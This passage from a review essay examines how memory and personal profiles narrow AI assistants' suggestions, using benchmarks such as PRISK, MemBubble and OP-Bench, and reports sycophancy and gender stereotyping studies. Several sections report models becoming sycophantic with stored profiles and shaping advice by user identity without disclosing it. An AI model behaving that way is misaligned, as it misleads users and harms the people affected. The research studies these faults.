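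*BenchPreS* leaves out preferences that annotators disagreed about. It also drops ten of its 49 combinations of recipient and task because the right choice depended too much on the relationship, as in negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. These exclusions make the errors found in the remaining cases more convincing, but everyday requests for advice may be more like the excluded cases.

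Language may also affect the results. RPEval's items are in Chinese, and *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) ran a translated version on newer open models such as Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B.

Relying on models to judge the answers is a more serious weakness. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five model judges on whether answers in 403 scenarios made proper use of the assistant's information about the user. The judges were unreliable even with the user's full history. When an answer used too little personal information, they often detected a problem but classified it as using too much. People did substantially better, and the judges did much better when they could compare two answers.

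The judges in RPEval and *BenchPreS* had easier tasks. RPEval's judge was given the correct role in advance, and the *BenchPreS* judge only had to identify whether a message reflected a given preference. The *BenchPreS* judge agreed with a human annotator on 88.67% of 300 outputs. Model judges therefore seem usable when people have already decided what role a preference should play, but not when the judge has to decide, as it would in a live product where nobody has labelled the preferences in advance.

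Filter-bubble errors are harder to judge because the judge has to detect what an answer leaves out. RPEval gives its judge only the answer written with the preference, without an answer written without memory for comparison. The agreement of 0.87 covers all five types of error together, so it doesn't establish how well the judge detects missing options.

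## Counting the useful options an answer leaves out

A judge can't detect that an answer about Leeds lacks museums without information on what a good answer could have included. To measure preference narrowing, Wang and colleagues therefore list possible options for each question and count how many an answer covers. Their test, PRISK, compares answers written with and without information about the user.

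### Building the list

PRISK pairs each of 50 simulated users with each of 100 open-ended advice questions, such as which kinds of side income are common. Each user has a profile with ten entries: age, gender, marital status, education, profession, finances, health, mental health, emotional state and one stated preference. Only the last is a preference, so the test measures how much personal information in general narrows an answer.

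For each question, a model reads the answers written for all 50 users and extracts every main suggestion. It then merges near-duplicates, so freelance photography and real estate photography both become "photography". Next, a model marks which options on the merged list are useful to each user. It is told not to be too strict. For example, it should treat research scientist as an impractical job for someone who dropped out of high school, but consulting as reasonable for someone with a physical illness. Finally, the judge, GPT-5.1, records which options each answer covers.

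In a pilot with four questions, new options had mostly stopped appearing after about 20 users, so the lists probably contain nearly everything these models tend to suggest. But the lists exclude any option that no model mentions, so PRISK does not penalise answers for leaving it out. For example, if every answer about class sizes omitted Tennessee's STAR experiment, PRISK would not detect the omission.

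Six people checked 34 of the model's usefulness judgements and agreed with the model 84% of the time on average, though individual rates ranged from 71% to 97%. They reviewed only options the model had selected as useful, so they could catch options it should have dropped but not useful ones it had wrongly dropped.

### Four measures

Let U be all the options on the list, A the ones that are useful to this user, C the ones in the answer written with information about the user, and N the ones in the answer without it. Three of the measures are then simple fractions:

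coverage rate = |C| / |U|

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

relative coverage = |C| / |N|

Suppose 12 of the 20 options on a list are useful to the user. Without her profile, the model names ten options, nine of them useful. With her profile, it names five, four of them useful.

| | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rate | 10/20 = 0.50 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Useful-item recall | 9/12 = 0.75 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
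| Relative coverage | – | 5/10 = 0.50 |

Useful-item recall is the main measure, because it ignores the loss of options that the user couldn't use anyway.

The fourth measure, the attribute exclusion rate, measures whether a personal attribute such as age keeps useful options out of the answers. Despite its name, it falls as exclusion gets worse. Wang and colleagues take values well below 1 as a sign that an attribute systematically leads the model to leave out useful options. The rate lies between 0.66 and 0.73 in all ten of their published examples, even for a user whose answer covered more options with her profile than without it, so it is of little use for judging how narrow any one answer is.

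### Results for 13 models

All 13 models covered far fewer useful options when they had information about the user. The table gives useful-item recall for six of them and the average for all 13. The newest are GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026.

| Model | No user information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5% | 46.9% | 85.1% | 39.1% |
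| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0% | 40.6% | 44.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7% | 49.8% | 61.1% | 50.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 81.3% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 39.6% |

Across the 13 models, recall ranged from 71.3% to 87.4% without user information and from 22.1% to 50.7% with both a profile and retrieved conversations. A profile alone lowered recall by an average of 38 percentage points, and retrieved conversations alone lowered it by 26. If these losses added up, average recall with both would be about 17%, but it was nearly 40%. The profile and the conversations probably lead models to leave out many of the same options.

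The profile lowered scores more than retrieved conversations did in every model, although the gap was under two points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The gap was widest in GPT-5.4-mini, whose score barely dropped when it had only retrieved conversations. The separate step that decides whether to search memory may again explain some of this.

### Short answers also score low

Useful-item recall falls whenever an answer gets shorter, whatever the reason. In the worked example, if the model had used the profile perfectly and listed five options that all suited the user, recall would be 5/12, or 0.42, the highest possible for a five-item list. The longer answer without the profile scored 0.75. Someone who wants a few good ideas might still prefer the five-item list. A model could also raise its recall by listing everything it can think of.

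The share of options in an answer that are useful to the user helps show whether the assistant selected well or merely left options out. Wang and colleagues don't report this share, but it can be calculated from the counts they publish for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the question with the longer list, five users' answers together contained 55 options, of which 44 (80%) were useful to the user who received them. Of all the options on the lists, 67% were useful. The answers therefore favoured useful options, though answers written without a user profile might have done so too.

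On the other published question, the judge marked all 13 options as useful to all five users. There was nothing unsuitable to filter out, yet the answers with a profile covered only three to six of the 13. A fairer test would ask for the same number of suggestions with and without the profile.

Relative coverage has a different problem, which is that the generic answer used for comparison varies. This answer is written without user information, so it should be the same for everyone, but the generic answers for the five users on this question covered five, six, seven, eight and nine options. The first user's own answer covered six, so it looks broader than a generic answer that covered five and narrower than one that covered nine.

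### One answer or many

Recall can be measured for a single answer or for everything a model suggests over repeated attempts. Suppose 12 options are useful and every answer lists five of them. The model gives the same five each time if it has a profile, and picks five at random if it doesn't. A user who asks once gets five useful options either way. After five attempts, the answers without a profile would together cover about 11 of the 12, a pooled recall of 0.93, while the answers with a profile would still cover only five, or 0.42.

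Wang and colleagues sampled each of the published personalised answers 20 times "to ensure reasonable coverage", which suggests that they pooled the options. A separate statistical analysis in the same paper points the other way. They took 200 pairs of a user and a question, had each pair answered under all four conditions, and fitted the model

Y = β₀ + β₁ · Profile + β₂ · Memory + β₃ · (Profile × Memory) + u + ε

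Here Y is the score, Profile and Memory equal 1 when the model has that information and 0 when it doesn't, u adjusts for how high each pair scores in general, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β₁, which is the effect of adding only a profile, is −0.055, or 5.5 points if recall runs from 0 to 1. It ought to match the drop in the table, which is 38 points. The coefficient for retrieved conversations is −0.025, compared with a drop of 26 points in the table.

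A difference in units doesn't explain this. The judge scored irrelevant mentions and sycophancy from 1 to 5, and their profile coefficients convert to drops of 51 and 52 points out of 100, close to the 49 and 56 in the main results. Only the narrowing figures disagree. The regression may have used single answers and the table pooled ones, in which case a user who asks once would lose much less than the table suggests. The regression may also have covered different models or questions.

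A further check also leaves the size of the loss in a single answer uncertain. Wang and colleagues varied the number of retrieved conversations from one to seven and found that it made little difference to recall. But with a profile and three conversations, the setting used in the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 62.5% in this check and 30.6% in the main results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.4% and 46.9%. The evidence that personal information narrows answers is still consistent, since recall fell in every model.

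### Which users lose which options

The young, female and unwell users whose side-income suggestions left out better-paid work come from a case study within PRISK. For each of 42 kinds of side income, Wang and colleagues compared two groups of simulated users:

difference = share of users with the attribute who got the option − share of users without it who got it

They tested each difference with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the attribute had no effect. The loss of consulting as an option for users in poor health is notable because the instructions for judging usefulness list consulting as reasonable for someone who is ill.

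The losses were large for some users. A teenage musician's answer covered 13% as many options as the answer given without user information, and a martial-arts studio owner's covered 20% as many. Across this question and one about stress at work, 33 of 40 users got a narrower answer.

The comparison can't show which attribute caused a loss. The young users probably also differed from the older ones in income, education and profession, and any of these could have affected the suggestions. With 42 options tested at a 5% significance threshold, about two options per attribute could differ by chance.

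A stronger design changes one attribute and keeps everything else the same. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) did this in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, using 6,000 open-ended requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. They matched the candidates' qualifications, ages and occupations and varied only the stated gender. Standard terms such as health benefits came up about equally for men and women. But 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, while 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options were in advice to men.

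These are shares of mentions, so they don't show how often the models left a term out of their answers to either group. If the models rarely mentioned client engagement, most of their answers to men left it out too. But the requests contained nothing about family or priorities, so gender alone must have produced the difference.

Born and colleagues then sent 80,000 requests to four models, three of which (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) Wang and colleagues also tested. This time only a first name and pronouns revealed the candidate's gender. The models ranked 25 terms by priority and placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. They also recommended higher target salaries for men, by between $1,594 and $15,915 depending on the model. The models had to rank the whole list and couldn't omit anything,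 so this part of the study shows only a change in emphasis. That change could lead to omissions if a user asked for only three priorities.

Financial advice for Indian users shows a similar pattern. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that men received broader suggestions about skills and more complex estate planning, including trusts, while women received narrower advice on saving tax. The problem also predates current memory features. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots made racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their race or only hinted at it. The chatbots did not disclose that the user's identity had influenced their answers.

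An assistant with memory may have stored a user's name, age and health details, even if she doesn't mention them in her current question. The results on gender and race suggest that the assistant can narrow her options without a stored preference.

### Asking the same question ten times

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, avoid the problem of answer length by asking for only one suggestion at a time. They ask a model the same question ten times and count the different answers. They criticise earlier tests of narrowing for relying on invented conversation histories, so they took user preferences from two public collections of real chats with assistants.

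Each of the researchers' 1,000 items pairs a preference with a question from the same category but about a different situation. For example, one user prefers Python for writing small programs that run on Amazon's cloud service. The matching question would ask for a programming language for some other purpose, without mentioning Python or ruling it out. The researchers mixed the conversation that revealed the preference with up to 50 unrelated ones and ran several memory systems on the whole history.

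A model judge then sorted the ten answers into groups that would be equally useful to the user. The first measure is the number of groups. The second is entropy, which also reflects how evenly the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. If three different answers come up five, three and two times, H is about 1.49 bits. If one answer comes up nine times and another once, H is 0.47 bits.

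Averaged over six models and five memory systems, memory reduced the number of different answers by 25.0% and entropy by 34.1%. GPT-6-Sol, the newest model in the test, had the largest average loss, giving 3.67 different answers without memory and between 2.16 and 2.81 with it. The share of questions that got the same answer all ten times rose from about 6% without memory to about 34% with it. Answers also matched the stored preference more often where variety fell further, so the models were not simply becoming more repetitive.

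When Tan and colleagues skipped the memory system and gave the models the entire conversation history, variety hardly changed on average. The history still contained the preference, but among thousands of words about other things. A memory system that extracts the preference and places it next to the question seems to give it much more influence, although Claude Haiku 4.5 also lost variety with the full history. In a smaller test on 200 questions, the loss generally shrank as the number of unrelated conversations grew, but some remained even with 100. With one system, MemoryBank, the loss fell from 1.31 answers with no unrelated conversations to 0.67 with 100. Long-standing users might therefore see less narrowing than people who have just started using memory.

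This method doesn't require anyone to decide which options are useful, so it can't show whether the lost answers were worth having. Someone who likes Python for one task may well want it for the next, and Tan and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether a preference applies to a given question. They also kept only questions that had drawn varied answers in an earlier trial without memory, so the 25% figure applies to very open questions. When answers vary less, someone who asks once is more likely to get the suggestion her record predicts.

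### Repetition across related questions

Narrowing can also show up when a user asks several different questions and keeps getting similar replies. OP-Bench has 882 items that test for this. Hu and colleagues took long conversations from an existing dataset and treated one speaker in each as the user, for a total of 20 users. For each of a user's interests, a model generated narrower topics and then several questions about each topic. For example, a user who often talks about working from home might ask how to stay productive, how to concentrate on long days and how to deal with distractions.

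For N replies with embeddings e₁ to e_N, the repetition score is

S = 1 − [2 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

A higher S means more varied replies. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 72 out of 100, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.28. With a memory system called MemU, it scored 54, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.46.

The benchmark's total score, which fell by 26% to 61%, covers repetition and two other problems, and the three parts fell by very different amounts. The table shows the average score for each part across six models and four memory systems, where higher is better.

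| Part of the test | Without memory | With memory | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant use of memory | 99 | 37 | 63% |
| Sycophancy | 73 | 43 | 41% |
| Repetition | 66 | 51 | 23% |

The total therefore mostly reflects assistants that bring up irrelevant details or agree too readily. Repetition, the part closest to narrowing, fell by between 8% and 43%, depending on the model and memory system. The most elaborate systems did worst on irrelevance, but this pattern doesn't hold for repetition. With two of the Qwen3 models, simple retrieval made replies more repetitive than any other system did.

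Some of the published totals also don't match the scores they summarise. The largest reported fall, 61.1%, is for Qwen3-235B with a system called MEMOS, which has a reported total of 31.6. Averaging its three parts with the method that reproduces the same model's total without memory gives 37.1, which would be a fall of 54%. That method gives falls of between 32% and 54% across all combinations.

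Replies can be similar without the user having missed anything. Good advice on concentrating at home should overlap with good advice on avoiding distractions. Embeddings also pick up tone and phrasing, and the models had instructions to talk like a friend and personalise their replies. In one published set, the three replies to a user called Joanna open with "Hey Joanna!", "Absolutely, Joanna!" and "Absolutely", and all encourage her with questions about her own tastes or writing. These shared features raise the similarity even if the suggestions differ.

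Hu and colleagues selected questions that make the falls larger than they would be in everyday use. Annotators compared replies written with and without memory, and kept a question only if the reply with memory seemed inappropriate by comparison, which left 1,700 of 4,289 candidates. Readers can use the scores to compare how well models and memory systems cope with difficult questions, but not to estimate how often an ordinary user would meet the problem.

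## Whether narrowed answers harm people and add up over time

A benchmark can show that an answer lost options without showing that anyone was worse off. People who worry about narrowing usually have more in mind than one dull Saturday in Leeds, and their argument needs four premises:

1. Narrowed answers are worse for the user.
2. Users don't notice the missing options, so they don't ask for them.
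3. The system stores what users do with narrowed answers, which narrows later answers too.
4. Over time, people choose from a smaller range of things or hold narrower beliefs.

The first two conditions are enough for a single bad decision, such as never applying for a job that would have suited the user. Harm that builds up over many small decisions requires all four. Researchers have good evidence about which answers people prefer, but almost none about how narrowing develops over months.

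### What people prefer when they see both answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the October 2026 study, had 87 users compare answers written with and without their memories. The researchers gave the models one of three instructions for using memory. The conservative one allowed memories only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary one allowed them where relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive one encouraged personal context whenever possible.

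| Instruction | Preferred the answer without memory | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

The ordinary result is close to a tie. If the 821 judgments were split evenly between the three instructions, its 3.2-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The gap of nearly 15 points under the aggressive instruction is harder to explain by chance.

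People's preferences also depended on the model. Under the ordinary instruction, they preferred the answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%). With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the answers without memory (59.5% to 30.7%).

These figures cover only a selected set of questions. For each participant, a model compared 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept the 15 pairs with the largest differences that the memories could explain. Most of the other pairs presumably differed less, so users would have had less reason to care. The researchers also left out questions that depended on earlier conversations, where memory might help most.

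One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The answer with memory scheduled the main work from noon to 2 p.m. because the participant was usually most productive around noon. The answer without memory was less specific about the time and added a check of the slides on another device the next morning. The participant much preferred the answer without memory but gave no reason.

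Breadth seems to have had little effect on such choices. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the clear preferences to see which features of an answer predicted them. Broader coverage had a coefficient of −0.083, compared with +0.646 for more headings and +0.571 for greater length. Longer answers tend to cover more, so the length coefficient may include some of the effect of breadth. The study compares whole answers, so it doesn't measure how much people mind losing options.

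Wang and colleagues come closer to that question, because they asked annotators to rate how useful the answers in each part of PRISK were, from 1 to 5. In the table, a lower test score means that information about the user changed the answers more.

| What the test measured | Score without user information | Score with profile and conversations | Usefulness without | Usefulness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
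| Useful options covered | 81.3% | 39.6% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Avoiding irrelevant mentions of the user | 99.9% | 54.0% | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 86.9% | 25.3% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The personalised answers covered about half as many useful options, but annotators rated them only slightly less useful. Annotators gave higher ratings to answers with more irrelevant personal remarks. The published percentages are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 ratings per condition, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The annotators were rating answers written for simulated users, not for themselves.

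Losing half the options might do so little harm because someone who will pick only one thing to do cares mostly about the best option on the list. Suppose her enjoyment of each option is a random number between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best of n options is then n / (n + 1), which is 0.91 for ten options and 0.83 for five. Cutting the list from ten to five therefore lowers her expected enjoyment by about 8%.

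The loss would be smaller if the assistant kept the options she likes most, and much larger if one option were far better than the rest, as may happen when she is choosing a career. Narrowed answers therefore seem slightly worse on average for everyday questions, but could be much worse for a few important ones.

### Why a missing option is hard to notice

Participants in the preference study saw both answers side by side, which ordinary users almost never do. A user who sees only one list of five pleasant suggestions won't notice what is missing unless she already knows what else was possible. She can see an irrelevant remark, and a factual mistake may conflict with something she reads later, but an omission gives her neither clue. If she takes a suggestion and enjoys it, she will probably trust the list more.

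No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether users can tell that a stored preference has removed options. The closest evidence is about opinions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, built a chat-based search system on GPT-4 and asked people to research disputed subjects such as universal health care. Some got a neutral version, and others got one biased towards or against their existing view.

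Participants then rated the system's bias on a scale where 3 meant neutral and higher numbers meant it favoured their side. The neutral version averaged 3.05 and the opposing one 2.64, a statistically significant difference. The agreeing version averaged 3.28, which was not significantly different from neutral (p = 0.13). People noticed when the system disagreed with them, but there was no clear evidence that they noticed when it took their side. Each version had about 75 participants, so a larger study might find that users do notice agreement a little.

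Users can tell that an assistant is tailoring its answers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's a profile based on a survey, and a third's nothing about the user. People in the first two groups rated their chatbot as considerably more personalised than the third group did. But users who notice the tailoring may not know what an answer left out.

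People may also see little need to check the answers they get. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews with 20 people who all preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought it was less biased. It also cites a study in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return to the models that gave them.

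A user who suspects that an answer is too narrow can easily fix the problem by asking a question such as "What else is there besides climbing?" The risk is therefore greatest when the user knows too little about the subject to suspect anything.

### How narrowing could feed on itself

Suppose the woman in Leeds gets five climbing suggestions, picks the crag and later tells the assistant how it went. The system records that she enjoys climbing outdoors. The record would look the same if she had chosen the crag over a museum, but no museum was on the list. The next answer is then based on what seems to be a stronger preference.

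A toy model shows what the strength of this loop depends on. Let π be the share of outings on which she would choose climbing from a full list, and a the share of her recorded outings that the assistant planned. If it suggests only climbing and she always accepts, the share of climbing in her record eventually settles at

p = a + (1 − a) · π

With π at 30%, climbing makes up 37% of her recorded outings if the assistant planned a tenth of them, 65% if it planned half and 93% if it planned nine in ten. The more she relies on the assistant, the more the record overstates how much she likes climbing. Real users get bored and refuse suggestions, which would weaken this feedback loop.

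There is some evidence for individual steps in the loop. ChatGPT creates nearly all its saved memories without being asked, so the loop can run without the user's approval. In the DeepMind trial, people disclosed more personal information from one session to the next, and the number of disclosures grew faster when the chatbot had memory. This result was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of disclosures narrowly missed statistical significance.

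Users may also start to tell the assistant less. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people for 14 days as they used an emotional-support chatbot with memory. Their opening messages became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the whole period, while their ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness rose slightly. Perhaps they had learned that they could explain less, or perhaps they had grown tired of typing. A shorter message leaves more for the assistant to fill in from stored preferences.

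One participant in a small pilot study, *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025), said the assistant increasingly refined its focus around their chosen topic. The researchers treated this as a success, and it may have been one for that user, but an assistant caught in a loop would probably give the same impression at first.

Other evidence suggests that narrowing does not keep reinforcing itself. Tan and colleagues found that it generally weakened as unrelated conversations accumulated in a user's history. If someone who asks about climbing also asks about cooking, tax and her daughter's homework, the system has more than climbing to draw on.

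No published study appears to have followed real users for months while measuring the range of options their assistants offered. Akbulut and colleagues didn't count options, and they assigned a topic for each day, so participants couldn't drift towards their favourite subjects. Wang and colleagues note that PRISK doesn't capture long-term use or changing memories. A direct test would ask the same open question from a few hundred real accounts every month, with memory on and off, and check whether the difference in the range of options grows.

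### When answers mirror opinions

Much of the concern about lasting harm comes from research on sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), an MIT and Penn State study that appeared at a 2026 conference, used real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions each.

The researchers then gave these conversations, or a memory profile made from them, to five models along with ten new requests for personal advice. They adapted the requests from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose cases where other users had decided that the poster had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

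| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the memory profiles, may matter more than the information in them. Adding unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user also made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9, so information about the user may not be the main cause of the sycophancy. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, was the only one not significantly affected by either kind of user information.

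Two of the models explained policies on ten political subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to each student's conversations. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. The match was a quarter to half a point closer when students said the model had inferred their politics very accurately than when it made no inference.

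The study didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Shomik Jain, its lead author, told MIT's news office that heavy users may find themselves in "an echo chamber that you can't escape", but the experiment didn't test that risk.

Wang and colleagues showed more directly that stored preferences can determine which side an answer takes. When they reversed the user's stated preference on questions like the one about Hegel, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. This part of their analysis began with 1,000 questions that had already produced sycophantic answers. If the reversal test used the same questions, the 94.8% applies only to answers that were already slanted and doesn't measure how common slanted answers are.

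These results don't settle the question for dinners or holidays. An assessment of Hegel should be much the same whoever asks for it, so a reversal is a clear fault. But if the assistant's record of a user changes from "loves spicy food" to "can't stand spicy food", its restaurant suggestions should change too. A perfect assistant could therefore score close to 100% on a reversal test about dinner. To find narrowing, researchers would have to check whether places that suit either taste, such as a good Italian restaurant, are suggested in both cases.

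An assistant can also narrow its answers without becoming more sycophantic, so a test for one problem does not reliably detect the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out many more useful options in PRISK when given retrieved conversations, but its score for avoiding sycophancy was slightly better with them (52.1%) than without them (49.0%).

The harm also differs. A man whose assistant wrongly tells him that he treated his sister fairly comes to believe something false, and this harms his sister too. Someone who eats only Sichuan food on holiday misses some good meals, but she believes nothing false and can choose differently the next evening. Advice about careers, money or health falls between these cases, because a missing option can leave the user with a mistaken idea of what is possible.

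### Whether choices and beliefs follow

Chat-based search seems to affect how people look for information more than what they believe, at least over a single session. In the first of two experiments, Sharma and colleagues had 115 people research a disputed subject and write a short essay, using either ordinary web search or a neutral chat-based system that drew on the same balanced documents. On a measure of how far people's queries favoured their existing view, the average was 1.5% with web search and 15% to 16% with chat.

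The essays were no more one-sided after chat, and people's stated attitudes hardly changed. But when they later read one article that matched their views and one that didn't, those who had used chat favoured the matching article by 1.8 to 1.9 points on average, compared with 0.8 points for those who had used web search. The system was neutral and had no memory, so the one-sidedness came from the users' own questions.

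The second experiment compared the neutral, agreeing and opposing versions in 223 people. The measure of one-sided queries was 43% with the agreeing version and 16% with the neutral one. Attitudes moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale with the agreeing version and didn't move with the neutral one, but this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The opposing version didn't lead people to search more widely.

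The jump from 16% to 43% is the best evidence of a feedback loop in these studies, since agreeable answers led people to ask more one-sided questions. But the session lasted about 20 minutes, the researchers built in the bias deliberately, and the model dates from 2023. The result may also not apply to choices like picking a restaurant, where people have less of a position to defend than when arguing about health care.

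Evidence on whether people act on personalised advice is mixed. After the first session of the DeepMind trial, both groups with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than the group without personalisation. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off. The group with a survey profile largely caught up over the following days.

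At the end of the trial, participants also judged a chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Those who had used the chatbot with memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation, but they accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones. The second result was exploratory and might not hold up, but it is more relevant to narrowing because the suggestions in a narrowed answer are nearly always plausible.

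Akbulut and colleagues also summarise earlier work on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to the listener had a small effect compared with changing the model or its rhetorical strategy. But Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones.

An answer can affect a choice without being especially persuasive. Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. If users tend to act on whatever list they get, omitting an option may be enough to rule it out.

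### Why earlier filter bubbles were weaker than feared

Pariser's warning about search engines and social networks relied on similar reasoning, and researchers who collected data found little support for parts of it. In their review of that work, Sharma and colleagues report findings that people avoid opposing views less than the theory predicted and that some look for them. People can also find varied sources more easily than before because there is so much to choose from online.

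Some of this should carry over to assistants. The woman in Leeds also has her parents' suggestions, a map, posters at the station and any search engine she likes. Personalisation has also affected users less than expected in other ways. Akbulut and colleagues found that it didn't change how close people felt to the chatbot or how useful they found it. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues found that access to past chats had no effect on users' enjoyment or their social and emotional health.

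This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Research on filter bubbles has mostly concerned politics, where people keep hearing the other side whether they want to or not. If an assistant leaves out a canal walk, there is no other side promoting it. The comparison also assumes that people will keep using other sources. After five days, participants in two of the three DeepMind groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. One of these was the group without personalisation, so memory was not the cause. The trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so it can't show how much of the change was due to using one.

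The evidence is even thinner for news. According to CJR, as of April 2026 no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news and sources a chatbot presents.

### When everyone gets the same answer

Turning personalisation off has its own drawback, because general answers can be too uniform. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper, argues that developers train models to please an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of the people who rate answers in training like directness and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on their combined ratings will be direct with everyone. The paper also cites evidence that models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe Western customs. A Tamil bride might get a better answer from an assistant that takes her background into account, including ideas that the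 standard reply leaves out.

Personalisation can thus make answers more varied across a population but less varied for each person. This effect can be measured with entropy, which Tan and colleagues used to measure the spread of answers. Suppose four people with different hobbies ask what to do on a free day. A general assistant suggests a museum or a market with equal probability. An assistant that lets preferences dominate always suggests the person's hobby. A third assistant suggests the hobby half the time and otherwise suggests the museum or the market.

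| Assistant | Variety for each person | Variety across all four |
|---|---|---|
| General answers only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Preference dominates | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Preference supports | 1.5 bits | 2.5 bits |

The assistant that lets preferences dominate sends the four people to four different places. This might please the owners of small climbing gyms and bookshops, but none of the four hears about the museum. The third assistant offers more variety than the general one on both counts, because it adds each person's hobby to the usual suggestions instead of replacing them.

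## Changing models and memory systems to reduce narrowing

Developers can try to reduce narrowing by changing which memories the system retrieves, the instructions for using them, how the model reasons before answering, or how the model is trained. Researchers have tried several of these changes, but they mostly tested whether a preference still appeared where it didn't belong, and rarely whether the answers regained the options that narrowing had removed.

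### Fetching fewer memories

The simplest change is to fetch a memory only if its similarity to the question passes a threshold. When Hannoon and colleagues tried this on PersistBench with a threshold of 0.50, the average rate of leakage from one area of life into another fell from 56.2% to 24.4%. But the models also failed to use helpful memories more often, with the rate rising from 23.3% to 71.3%. An assistant with this threshold would bring up climbing less often when a user asks about sightseeing, but it would also overlook her vegetarian diet more often when she asks about dinner.

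Grouping the memories by area of life had a smaller effect, but the best version avoided this drawback. Hannoon and colleagues had a model sort each user's memories under eleven fixed headings, such as health, finance and schedule, which lowered leakage by 5.7 percentage points. When the model could also add its own headings, such as "family", leakage fell by 8.8 points and failures to use helpful memories fell slightly, to 20.7%. Splitting the headings into subheadings lowered leakage by only 4.2 points.

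These tests used at most about 16 memories per question, while a long-standing user may have hundreds. Grouping also works best when the memory and the question clearly belong to different areas. A liking for bouldering and a question about a free Saturday would probably both come under "personal", so the headings would not help the woman in Leeds much.

A system can also check each fetched memory before the main model sees it. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for such a check. A memory passes only if leaving it out would make the response worse, so sharing a topic with the question is not enough. This is close to the improvement test. However, the prompt counts a generic response as worse when a tailored one is possible, and it tells the checker to keep a memory in close cases. A tailored answer about Leeds is possible, so the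 note about bouldering would probably pass.

Hu and colleagues compared five methods that are applied after the memories are fetched and before the model answers. Three of them (Reminder, Self-Critic and Few-Shot-CoT) prompt the model to judge whether the fetched memories are relevant. The other two (ComoRAG and MARAG) condense the memories into a shorter, more focused text. They tested each method with two models and four memory systems, 40 combinations in all. They measured over-personalisation with OP-Bench and memory of the user with LoCoMo, a test of how well a model answers questions about lengthy past conversations. The table summarises the results they highlight, which are for GPT-4o-mini.

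| Methods | Largest gain on OP-Bench | Effect on remembering the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder, Few-Shot-CoT, MARAG | 20.0% | Often worse, by up to 8.5% |
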